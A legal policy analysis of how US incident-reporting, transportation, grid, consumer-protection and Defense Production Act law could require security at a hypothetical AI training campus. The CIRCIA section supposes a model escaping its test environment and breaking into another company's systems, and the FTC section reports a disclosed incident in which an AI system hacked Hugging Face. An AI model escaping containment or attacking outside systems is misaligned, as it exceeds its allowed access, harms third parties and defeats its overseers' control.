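The only duty that comes with belonging to a critical infrastructure sector is incident reporting. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires covered companies to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

These duties are not yet in effect because they depend on a final rule that CISA has not published. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, then missed its October 2025 legal deadline and two target dates of its own. It sent the final version to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and the review was still open on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the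 expected effective date.

The proposed rule would cover any company in one of the 16 sectors that exceeds the federal size limit for a small business in its industry. It would also cover some smaller companies that meet criteria specific to their sector. CISA estimated the total at about 316,000 organizations, as Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) notes. At the example site, the proposal would probably work out as follows:

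| Company | Likely coverage under the proposed rule |
|---|---|
| A (owner) | Uncertain. It is large enough, but a private landlord does not clearly belong to any of the sectors. |
| B (operator) | Almost certainly covered, as a large cloud company in the information technology sector. |
| C (tenant) | Probably covered, as a large software developer in the same sector. |

The final rule could change this. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* points out that the proposal relies on old sector descriptions, many from 2015, which Homeland Security did not write for regulatory purposes. Industry and members of Congress have objected that the proposal is too broad. A new AI sector might not settle whether the rule covers company A, because CIRCIA defines the sectors using the 2013 directive, not the President's current list.

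If a covered company does not report, CISA can ask it for information. If the company does not give an adequate answer within 72 hours, CISA can issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, the Attorney General can ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. CIRCIA does not set a fine for the original failure to report, so a company that answers the first request may face no penalty for missing the deadline.

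The theft of developer C's model weights over a network would very likely count as a substantial incident, since it is a serious loss of confidential information. An explosive thrown at a generator would not normally count, because CIRCIA covers attacks on information systems. It is less clear whether C would have to report an incident in which one of its own models escaped its test environment and broke into another company's computers. The duty to report falls on the company that experiences the incident. The other company plainly did, but C could argue that nobody had attacked its own systems.

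### The 2026 argument over an AI sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation and the American Security Project both want the President to create a new sector with CISA in charge, but they define it differently. Americans for Responsible Innovation would include models, their weights, chips, data centers and the platforms that deliver AI services. The American Security Project would include only AI data centers. At the example site, the broader sector would plainly include developer C, while the narrower one might cover only the companies that own and run the facility. Both groups call for security baselines as a separate measure.

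Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the Americans for Responsible Innovation report, told CyberScoop that CISA is the best choice to lead because it already manages eight sectors and can coordinate across the government. Hayden agreed that the report captured many critical industries, but predicted a turf war over which agency would lead. The Departments of Commerce and the Treasury have been more prominent in AI policy under President Trump. Hayden compared the proposal to the long campaign for a space sector, which has struggled because every agency must agree on the lead. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management center, expects the government to designate AI companies and data center operators eventually. He doubts that simply adding another sector would work well, because the existing 16 function so differently.

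CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has claimed a broad role for the agency without waiting for a designation. In June 2026 he said CISA would have "a foot in every single one" of three areas of AI security: protecting advanced models, using AI for defense, and helping organizations manage the risks of adopting it, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Prepares Wave of AI Initiatives Following New Executive Order*. He was describing CISA's work under the June executive order, not a new sector. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House already names data centers among the critical infrastructure the country should harden, alongside the power grid and hospitals. But it also promises to reduce the burden of complying with cyber regulations, as Mondaq's *White House’s New Cyber Strategy And Executive Order Seek To Deter Adversaries* (2026) explains, so the administration may not want designation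 to lead to new rules.

Owners have some reason to fear that designation would lead to binding security requirements. The government created the 16 sectors to organize voluntary cooperation, and Congress later used them to decide who must report cyber incidents. NSM-22 also tells regulators to consider the list of systemically important entities, where appropriate, when they apply security requirements. A company that accepted designation today to get better intelligence would take on no new duty to protect its site, but a later Congress could use that designation to impose one.

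## Security laws that already bind private owners

Pipelines, railroads, power companies, ports and nuclear plants must all meet federal security rules, which agencies issue under statutes Congress wrote for those industries. Most of these statutes do not cover the example site. The electricity law comes closest because regulators are extending it to large data centers, but their new rules govern how a site draws power from the grid, not how it protects its models. Consumer protection law covers almost any business, including all three companies at the example site, but a violation requires harm to consumers.

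### Transportation directives

Congress made the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, responsible for security in every mode of transportation, including aviation, railroads and pipelines. Under 49 U.S.C. 114(l)(2), if TSA's head determines that a security directive must go out immediately to protect transportation security, the agency issues it without public notice or comment. The directive expires after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board, a panel of officials from seven parts of the executive branch, ratifies it. A ratified directive can last up to a year, and TSA can then issue another.

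Until 2021 TSA relied on voluntary guidelines for pipeline cybersecurity. On May 7 of that year Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the East Coast, found that criminals had locked some of its business computers for ransom. The company shut down the whole pipeline to keep the attack from spreading to the computers that run it, and paid the attackers about $4.4 million. By the time it restarted the pipeline on May 12, thousands of filling stations had run out of fuel. Colonial's chief executive told a Senate committee that the attackers got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password.

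TSA issued its first pipeline directive before the end of the month. Owners of the most critical pipelines had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator available at any hour, and compare their defenses with the voluntary guidelines. A directive in July 2021 went much further, requiring specific technical measures by set deadlines. Operators objected that some of these measures suited office computers but could disrupt the older machines that control valves and pumps. A control computer may have to run for months without interruption, for example, and so may be unable to restart for an update as an office computer can.

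In July 2022 TSA rewrote the directive around four results that each operator had to achieve:

- Separate the business network from the control network, so that one can keep running if an attacker disables the other.
- Keep unauthorized people out of critical systems.
- Monitor those systems continuously and detect intrusions.
- Install security updates on a schedule based on risk.

Each operator wrote its own plan for achieving these results. Once TSA approved the plan, the operator had to follow it, and TSA could inspect for compliance.

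In November 2024 TSA proposed a regulation to make this approach permanent for pipelines and railroads. The comment period closed in February 2025. TSA had taken no further step by that August, and no final rule is known to have been issued since. The pipeline rules therefore still depend on an emergency power that TSA first used for them in 2021.

None of this covers companies A, B or C, since a training campus is not a form of transportation. A TSA directive could still affect company B if a railroad or pipeline operator ran critical systems on B's cloud, because the operator would need B's help to comply. But the directive would bind the operator and cover the operator's systems, not developer C's model weights.

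### The railroads' challenge

TSA extended its directives to railroads in December 2021, first requiring them to report information to the government (the law firm Wiley, *TSA Rail Cybersecurity Directives Show Increasing Government Regulation of Critical Infrastructure*, 2021). An October 2022 directive added protective measures, and TSA renewed it with changes each year. In 2023 TSA also began requiring railroads to test at least two objectives of their incident response plans annually (TSA, 2023).

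Two railroad companies that operate as CN challenged the 2024 and 2025 versions of TSA's directives. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit denied their petitions on August 21, 2025, in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration* (FindLaw). The directives covered railroads with annual revenue of at least $900 million, those that carry materials such as explosives and poisonous gases, and those that the military depends on. TSA had estimated that its proposed permanent program for freight railroads would cost about $100 million a year.

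CN mainly argued that a cyber threat that has lasted for years cannot be an "emergency", because an emergency is sudden and unforeseen. The word appears in the heading of the provision that grants TSA's power. The court conceded that the argument had "intuitive appeal" but started from the provision's text, which requires only that TSA has determined that it must act immediately. It also pointed to national emergencies that had lasted for decades. TSA had updated each directive with recent intelligence, and the Oversight Board had repeatedly ratified them.

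CN also lost its other arguments:

- TSA did not have to weigh costs against benefits, because the statute requires this for a "regulation" and does not mention a "security directive" in that provision.
- TSA had power over private railroads even though no single sentence in the statute mentions rail cybersecurity. The court put the power together from several provisions, above all TSA's responsibility for security in all modes of transportation.
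- The directives were not arbitrary, partly because they applied only to the most critical railroads.

The ruling helps a government that wants to regulate security quickly. The judges relied only on what TSA had written in the directives and did not use the classified material it had submitted. They accepted detailed requirements for private networks without requiring Congress to have named each one, and they gave weight to the agency's assessment of the threat.

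The Supreme Court's tariff decision, issued six months later, may have weakened some of the Seventh Circuit's reasoning. The Seventh Circuit treated long-running emergencies as proof that an emergency can last for years, while Chief Justice Roberts saw them as a reason to be careful about what powers an emergency brings. The two decisions are compatible because TSA's statute expressly provides for security directives, while IEEPA does not mention tariffs. But an agency without an equally clear statute should not expect the same result. No agency has a general responsibility for the security of AI facilities comparable to TSA's for transportation, so a court would have nothing from which to infer a similar power over the example site.

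### How grid security standards are made

Congress subjected the power grid to compulsory standards in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The law covers the bulk-power system, meaning the high-voltage network and the power plants needed to keep it stable, but not local distribution lines. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, drafts the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides whether to approve them.

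A new standard normally passes through these steps:

1. NERC approves a request that sets out the problem and the scope of the standard, and a team of specialists writes a draft.
2. Industry comments on the draft and votes on it. A draft needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass.
3. NERC's board adopts the standard and submits it to FERC.
4. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. It cannot rewrite the text itself.

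Once approved, a standard legally binds the companies it covers, and either NERC or FERC can enforce it (Federal Register, 2026). FERC can also order NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject. In March 2014, after gunmen damaged transformers at a California substation in 2013, FERC ordered NERC to submit a physical security standard within 90 days.

The grid's cybersecurity rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, cover much of what a data center security standard would need, including background checks for staff, locked and monitored equipment rooms, control of remote access, and plans for responding to attacks. In March 2026 FERC approved 11 updated standards so that power companies could use virtual machines securely, and added rules on remote users' passwords and intrusion detection for lower-risk systems, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen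 Reliability of American Power Grid*.

This process can be slow. FERC began asking about risky foreign equipment in September 2020. It finalized a rule five years later and gave NERC another 18 months to write the revised standards, as POWER Magazine's *FERC Acts on Four Reliability Standards* reports. The industry vote is also a security weakness, because companies help decide how strict their own rules will be. But it lets engineers who run the equipment point out requirements that would not work, a problem TSA had with pipelines in 2021.

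### Large data centers as users of the grid

Section 215 applies to "all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system". NERC's standards usually apply to power plants and transmission companies. Electricity customers have mostly been outside them, and FERC's current work on data centers may be its first effort to apply reliability rules directly to a class of customers, according to the National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026).

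The change came about because data centers can stop drawing power almost instantly. On July 10, 2024, a fault on a transmission line in the eastern United States set off a series of others, and about 1,500 megawatts of data center demand disappeared from the grid almost at once. A sudden fall in demand can be as dangerous as the loss of a power plant, because generators then produce more electricity than customers use. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* reports that NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024 and published its first paper on the risks in July 2025. In an alert that September, NERC asked power companies how well prepared they were.

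In May 2026 NERC issued its most serious kind of alert, which listed seven actions to take immediately. The alert went to companies already on NERC's register, so its instructions were for utilities dealing with data centers, not for the data centers themselves. On April 1 NERC had proposed to fix this by registering data centers. Its draft covered sites of 20 megawatts or more connected at 60 kilovolts, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*.

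FERC made NERC's timetable compulsory on July 16, 2026. Its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), issued under section 215(d)(5), required NERC to submit standards for "computational loads" by December 31. NERC also had to submit criteria for deciding which companies to register. The order did not itself register any data center, as the law firm Snell & Wilmer points out in *FERC Moves to Bring Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*.

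A much larger incident followed six days later, when a line fault in Virginia led data centers to drop nearly 3,800 megawatts of demand. That figure comes from a review by PJM, the region's grid operator, described in Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). PJM brought the system back within its limits in nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability. It concluded that the data centers were too sensitive to voltage changes and were disconnecting too early.

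In August, NERC raised its proposed thresholds to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts. According to Texas RE, which oversees reliability standards in Texas, these thresholds would cover 86 percent of the data center demand expected by the end of 2027, compared with 80 percent for a 75-megawatt threshold. The standards had passed their final industry ballot by October 15 (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted a proposal to FERC in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The standards and registration criteria do not bind data centers until FERC approves them.

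The example site is well within the proposed criteria. It draws 500 megawatts from the high-voltage grid, and the definition in NERC (2026), a presentation to Texas grid users, expressly includes AI training. The draft would register an owner and an operator separately:

| Company | Likely position under NERC's draft |
|---|---|
| A (owner) | Probably the registered owner, because it owns the campus and its electrical equipment. |
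| B (operator) | Probably the registered operator. A could argue that B is also the owner, because B's servers create the demand. |
| C (tenant) | Probably neither, although C's training jobs cause many of the changes in demand. |

Company A could challenge the whole arrangement in court, but FERC would probably win on whether the statute covers the company. Company A could argue that it only buys electricity, that states regulate retail sales, and that for 20 years after 2005 NERC did not register customers for drawing power. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would not have to accept FERC's interpretation. But the statute covers "all users", and a campus that takes 500 megawatts from the transmission network is a user in the ordinary sense. The incidents in 2024 and 2026 also show that such a customer can disturb the system that Congress told FERC to protect.

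### Why the grid standards cannot easily protect model weights

Section 215 limits the protections FERC can require, even where the section applies. It defines a reliability standard as a requirement to provide for the reliable operation of the bulk-power system. Reliable operation means running the system within its limits so that a sudden disturbance does not cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures. The definition includes disturbances caused by a cyberattack, but the attack must threaten the grid.

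The theft of developer C's model weights would not change how the campus draws power, so a requirement to encrypt the weights or cap the data leaving the site would have little to do with reliable operation.

The titles of NERC's first standards for data centers, listed in *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026), cover three subjects: connecting and modeling the load, exchanging operating data, and coordinating protective equipment and recording disturbances. None of these involves protecting model weights. NERC's existing cybersecurity standards would not protect the weights either, because they apply to computers whose loss or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes, and a server that stores model weights is not normally one of them.

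A later standard could still require some cybersecurity at the example site. An attacker who took over the job scheduler, cooling controls or backup power system could deliberately cause the swings in demand that the American Security Project warned about. FERC could reasonably require companies A and B to protect those systems, check the staff who control them, and restrict remote access. NERC must submit a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027, and that plan would be a natural place to propose these requirements.

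Such a rule would also make theft somewhat harder, since an intruder might use the same management network both to shut down servers and copy their contents. But FERC would have to justify each requirement by its effect on the grid. If it used a reliability standard mainly to protect trade secrets, it would be in much the same position as EPA with its water memorandum. Developer C's own systems, where staff decide who may download a model, would probably fall outside the standard.

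The Secretary of Energy has a related emergency power under section 215A, which Congress added in 2015. If the President declares a grid security emergency, the Secretary can, without notice, issue orders to owners, users and operators of critical electric infrastructure. Each order lasts up to 15 days, though the Secretary can renew it. The Secretary can use this power only to protect or restore the grid's reliability, so it has the same gap as section 215.

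### Ports and reactors

Port and nuclear security laws affect a data center only through its location or equipment. The Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002 requires port facilities that serve certain ships to have a security plan, which the Coast Guard approves and inspects. Coast Guard rules have also imposed cybersecurity duties on these facilities since July 2025. A training campus built inside a regulated port terminal might have to follow the terminal's plan, but the example site is on private land with no port.

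The Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission require guards, barriers, staff screening and cybersecurity at a licensed reactor. A data center next to the reactor does not take on these duties merely by buying its power, although a company that put a reactor on its own campus and held the license would have to protect the reactor. Neither law would require company B to secure servers that have nothing to do with ships or nuclear safety. (A separate program for facilities with dangerous chemicals lapsed in 2023.)

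### Consumer protection and data security

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it against most private companies, with exceptions for banks and a few other industries, so it covers far more companies than the industry statutes do. The section does not mention computer security, but the commission has used it against companies with poor security since the early 2000s.

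A practice is unfair under 15 U.S.C. 45(n) only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

The same provision lets the FTC consider established public policy as evidence but not as the main basis for its decision. It therefore could not call weak security unfair mainly because weak security helps a foreign government.

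The leading case on the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) power over cybersecurity is *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015). Hackers broke into the hotel company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and obtained payment details of more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges and said Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable form, allowed easily guessed passwords, and failed to use basic protections such as firewalls between its hotels and its corporate network.

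Wyndham argued that the FTC's authority over unfair business practices did not cover cybersecurity and that the FTC had never told companies what security the law required. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected both arguments. It found that Congress's narrower data security laws for particular industries did not take away the FTC's general power. It also found that Wyndham had fair notice, because companies could see from the statute that they had to weigh the likely harm to consumers against the cost of better protection. Under the ruling, a company could be responsible even when criminals directly caused the harm.

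*LabMD, Inc. v. FTC* (2018) limited what the FTC can order. An employee at LabMD, a small medical laboratory, had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with information on about 9,300 patients. The FTC found LabMD's data security unfair and ordered the company to adopt a "comprehensive information security program" reasonably designed to protect personal data.

The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order against LabMD. It assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was unfair, but objected that the order did not tell the company to stop any specific act. A court asked to punish a violation of the order would have had to decide what reasonable security was, and could have ended up supervising the company's whole security program. The FTC has since written more specific orders that require measures such as encryption,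 limits on access and regular outside assessments.

LabMD v. FTC is binding only in the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. But a company can challenge an FTC order wherever it does business, so an AI developer with customers across the country could choose that court. In practice, any FTC order against such a developer would need to name the specific protections it requires.

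The FTC also normally uses this power after something has gone wrong at a particular company. It investigates, then sues or negotiates a settlement, and the resulting order binds only that company. The agency can make general rules about unfair practices, but the procedure is long, and it must first have reason to believe the practice is widespread. It began considering a rule on data security in 2022 and has not completed one.

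### Whether stolen weights injure consumers

The FTC would have to show that the theft of developer C's weights harmed people as consumers, or was likely to. The theft would mainly injure C, which would lose the value of a model it paid to train, and harm to national security is not a consumer injury.

The FTC's easiest case would be a theft that also exposed personal information, such as users' conversations with C's chatbot. That would be close to *Wyndham*, although an operator might keep such records at a different site. A model can memorize some personal details from its training data, so the FTC could also claim that the weights themselves expose private information. The agency would then need evidence that a thief could extract enough of that information to cause substantial harm.

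The FTC could also argue that criminals would use the stolen model against the public. A thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards C built into its products and use the model to write convincing scams or break into bank accounts. People could not reasonably avoid this, because they would have no control over C's security and might never have used its products. *Wyndham* supports this argument, since it shows that a criminal's involvement does not excuse the company whose weak security made the crime possible.

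However, the causal chain from weak security to consumer injury is much longer here than in *Wyndham*, where hotel customers lost money because thieves stole their card numbers. A thief would have to steal C's model, adapt it and use it against people who had no link to C, and might have done the same harm with a model that anyone can download. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights and kept them for its own research, the FTC might find no injured consumer.

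The FTC could also act against Company C for deception if C failed to provide a level of protection it had publicly promised for its models, and the promise was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. This might make a company keep its security promises, but the company could avoid the risk by promising less. Company A, which only provides land and a building to other businesses, would rarely promise consumers anything about model security.

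### The 2026 inquiry into AI companies

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press article *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

*US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a New York Times report published in The Indian Express, gives more detail, quoting a person with knowledge of the confidential inquiry. The FTC will examine whether the companies have used unfair or deceptive practices, and will probably look at harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control. It planned to send formal demands for information and seek testimony from senior executives. The commission had taken its first steps before July, when OpenAI disclosed that its systems had hacked the AI company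 Hugging Face.

The inquiry may concern the limits a developer places on its own systems rather than protection against the theft of weights. Those limits were the relevant protections in the Hugging Face incident because the model was the source of the attack. The FTC could argue that weak limits are likely to injure the public, but it would still have to identify consumers who suffered or probably would suffer substantial harm. A hacked technology company may have a good claim of its own without showing harm to consumers.

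FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm from their products, and has resisted treating an AI tool as a person. President Trump has pointed to existing law enforcement as a way to "rein things in" without new regulation. These statements suggest the administration wants the FTC to have some role, but they do not change the statutory test.

*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that, as of October 1, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation or what action might follow. No result is publicly known. The FTC had already asked about OpenAI's security practices in a 20-page letter during its 2023 inquiry into the company, so such questions are within its usual work. Any settlements from the new inquiry could impose specific safeguards on individual developers, but they would not cover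 other developers' training sites.

### The four questions at the example site

The answers below assume that FERC approves NERC's proposal in roughly its current form.

| Law | Coverage | Power | Purpose | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation security law | Fail. The campus is not part of a transportation system. | Pass. TSA can issue detailed orders without notice. | Fail. The orders must protect transportation. | Pass, but only against transportation companies. |
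| Federal Power Act, section 215 | Probably a pass for A and B. C is probably outside. | Partial pass. Standards can include cybersecurity for systems that affect the grid. | Pass for attacks that disturb the grid. Fail for theft of weights. | Pass. NERC or FERC can act against a registered company. |
| Maritime Transportation Security Act | Fail. The campus is not at a port. | Pass. The Coast Guard can require security plans. | Fail. The plans protect ports and shipping. | Pass, but only against port facilities and ships. |
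| Atomic Energy Act | Fail. The campus has no reactor. | Pass. The commission can set strict security conditions. | Fail. The conditions protect nuclear material and safety. | Pass, but mainly against license holders. |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Pass for all three, though A has little contact with consumers. | Partial pass. The FTC can order specific protections after it proves a violation or agrees a settlement. | Pass for personal data. Doubtful for theft of weights alone. | Pass, but company by company. |

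## Ordering security through the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. It lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025. While the act is in force, the government can probably use it to buy computing services on secure terms, and it can require companies to report how they protect their models. The act is a much weaker basis for ordering an owner to secure a site from which the government buys nothing.

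### Short extensions and the 2025 lapse

Congress passed the act in 1950, early in the Korean War, with an expiry date. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals. The latest have been short, and the law that ended the 2025 lapse kept the act alive only until January 30, 2026. The annual defense authorization act then moved the date to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The December date comes from section 2004 of a stopgap funding law that President Trump signed on September 2 (Congressional Record, 2026).

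Funding for federal agencies runs out on the same day. The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) reports that Congress had not replaced the stopgap funding law by December 3. A new funding law would extend the act only if Congress included an extension in it.

Another lapse would probably have effects similar to the one in 2025. During that lapse, agencies could not issue new rated contracts, which suppliers must fill ahead of others, or add ratings to existing contracts. The law firm Haynes Boone wrote in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that agencies could arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already had a rating. A few sections of the Act never expire, including those on voluntary agreements between companies and on foreign investment reviews.

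A longer renewal might also narrow the act. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for H.R. 7688, which would extend the act to September 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would allow compulsory orders only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit would only modestly hinder an order about AI security, since the President can declare a national emergency himself. The bill had no Senate companion in August.

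### What counts as national defense

Every power in the act must serve the "national defense". The 1950 definition centered on the armed forces and the atomic energy program. Congress has since widened the definition, as Levin (2025) told a House subcommittee, and it now covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, and critical infrastructure protection and restoration.

Protecting the example site could qualify under the act as protecting critical infrastructure or as homeland security. The act defines critical infrastructure to include physical and computer systems whose "degradation or destruction" would be debilitating. An attack that halted training might meet that test if the government depended on the model, but theft, again, is hard to describe as degradation or destruction. Homeland security is a looser category, and a court would probably accept that it includes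 keeping an advanced model from a foreign intelligence service.

Recent administrations have read the act's definition of national defense broadly. In April 2026 President Trump determined that natural gas pipelines and storage were essential to national defense, and by October the government was using money from the act for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" under presidents of both parties. But even a very broad definition establishes only the act's purpose, and the power to give a company an order has to come from one of the act's operative sections.

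### Priorities and allocations

Title I contains the act's main compulsory powers. Under section 101(a), the President may require a company to perform contracts that promote the national defense before its other contracts, and to accept such contracts if it can perform them. He may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities". The act defines facilities broadly enough to include a data center building.

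The Department of Commerce runs the priorities system for most industrial goods and services. A rated order works roughly like this:

1. The Defense, Energy or Homeland Security Department determines that a program promotes the national defense. Commerce's list of approved programs already includes critical infrastructure protection.
2. An agency or contractor places an order that carries a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is rated.
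3. The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject an ordinary rated order, and 10 for one with the higher of the two ratings.
4. If it accepts, it reschedules other work where necessary and places rated orders with its own suppliers for what it needs.

A supplier may reject an order for a service it does not perform, or from a buyer that will not meet its regular terms of sale, but not merely because it would prefer another customer.

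Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. The Congressional Research Service describes this finding as a condition on Title I generally, but the act requires it only for market-wide control, so a rated order to one cloud company would not ordinarily need it.

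### A rated order with security terms

Suppose the Defense Department needs 50 megawatts of computing capacity, a tenth of the example site's, to train a military model. It sends company B a rated order that requires a separate cluster, no connection to the public internet, encrypted storage, and government-vetted staff.

The order could very likely include these terms. Military buyers routinely specify how suppliers must protect what they make for them, and a rating does not limit buyers to standard commercial products. Company B's best objection would be that Commerce's rules let it reject the order because it has never offered this kind of service. That objection is weaker the closer the order is to B's ordinary business. A cloud company that already sells isolated clusters to banks, for example, could hardly claim that isolation is a service it does not perform.

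The security terms could also apply to company A. If B needs a stronger fence or more guards to protect the cluster, it could place a rated order with A for that work. The priorities system therefore partly overcomes the problem of divided control at the site, because the duty passes from buyer to supplier without the agency having to deal with each company.

The terms would still cover only what the order needs. A fence and stricter controls on a shared management network would protect the whole campus, but encrypting the military model would not protect developer C's weights on the other 450 megawatts. To require protection for those weights, the government would need to order something from C, such as access to its model, and show that protecting the weights was part of supplying the service securely. This is easiest in the Pentagon contract variant, where C already supplies the Pentagon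 and the agency could add a rating by modifying the contract.

If an agency ordered a token amount of computing and attached a security standard for the entire campus, Company B would argue that the order was a regulation disguised as a purchase. A court might consider whether the government really needed the service, and an order for one rack would be difficult to defend if it came with a security plan for a 500-megawatt campus.

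### Security without a purchase

If the government only wants the site to be harder to rob and doesn't need computing, it could try to buy security itself. The Department of Homeland Security would place a rated order with company A and pay it to guard its own campus.

The act's wording gives this idea some support. It defines services to include efforts needed for national defense programs, and critical infrastructure protection is one of those programs. Company A can plainly guard its own land. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a manufacturer had delivered airliners late because it put Vietnam War orders first. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit read the priorities power broadly and accepted that even informal government requests could count as an exercise of it.

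The narrow reading relies on the word "priority". In the airliner case, military and civilian customers were competing for the same production. If the government only wants A to protect A's own property, there is no competing contract for the order to take priority over. A does not sell guard services, so it could also use Commerce's exception for services that a supplier does not perform. Commerce could amend that exception but not the underlying statute.

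The narrow reading is more convincing. Section 101 is about which customers are served first. If any private precaution became a "service" once an agency offered to pay for it, the government would have a general power over how businesses run their premises. Nobody appears to have used the act that way in more than 70 years, and a similar lack of precedent counted against the tariffs in *Learning Resources*.

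The critical infrastructure language is more naturally used to help an owner that wants to improve its security. If a company decided to install vehicle barriers and intrusion sensors but faced a long wait, the government could authorize priority ratings for those purchases. This would compel the suppliers to fill the company's orders early, but the company would still decide whether to buy the equipment.

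### An allocation order

The government's best textual argument for imposing a security standard without buying anything is its power to allocate. Section 101(a)(2) lets the President allocate facilities and services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. An order could allocate the example site's computing capacity to developer C on condition that A, B and C each met the standard. If the condition was not met, the capacity would go to someone else or sit idle.

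The Supreme Court considered nearly identical wording in *L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944). During the Second World War, Congress let the President allocate scarce materials, also "upon such conditions" as he thought necessary. A fuel oil dealer in Washington broke the rationing rules by supplying oil without collecting coupons, and the government suspended its right to receive oil for resale. The Court upheld the suspension, reasoning that a dealer who ignored rationing was a wasteful distributor of scarce oil, so keeping oil away from it was part of allocating the supply. The Court added that the government could not use the power simply to punish.

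*Steuart* can support a broad reading in which allocation includes conditions on how a business behaves, enforced by cutting off supply. But it also supports a limit, because the condition in that case concerned getting oil to the people entitled to it. A requirement that company B screen its technicians has no such connection to distributing scarce computing power. It might have one if the government were distributing AI chips in a wartime shortage and refused to send them to sites where an enemy could steal or destroy them.

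Commerce's rules point toward the narrow reading. They treat allocation as a fallback for when supply is too short for rated orders to meet defense needs, or when rated orders would cause severe and prolonged disruption. An allocation directive can require a company to take or refrain from certain actions, but the examples in the rules concern diverting or limiting production and use. The best-known recent allocation fits this pattern, since the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves in the country for American hospitals.

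An order imposing security conditions on every frontier training facility would also face a problem under the major questions doctrine. The Act's word "conditions" is broader than "regulate … importation," the phrase at issue for tariffs, because it expressly covers setting terms. But the power to shut down the training of advanced models unless companies accept those terms is a very large one to find in a law about supply. The order would be more likely to survive during a war, with an actual shortage and a short list of sites, than as a permanent program.

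### Who favors the broad and narrow readings

No court has decided how much authority the act gives the government over AI security, so the competing readings come mostly from administrations and commentators. The Biden administration read the act broadly enough to demand reports from AI developers. The Pentagon under President Trump went further and claimed that it might force a developer to supply a model on the Pentagon's terms. Among commentators, the Institute for Law & AI is more open to broad uses of the act, while Ball, Frazier, and the Mercatus Center favor narrow readings.

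The act's history gives some support to the narrow reading, because Congress let the act's most direct power over private plants lapse. The original act let the President requisition property, but that title expired in 1953 along with price and wage controls, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. A company could argue that Congress did not implicitly keep a similar power in the parts it renewed. This argument is stronger against a takeover of the campus than against a limited security order.

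### The threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of that week to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic already supplied the Pentagon but did not allow it to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company if it refused. Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon was contradicting itself by threatening both to exclude the company as a security risk and to commandeer its model as essential to national security.

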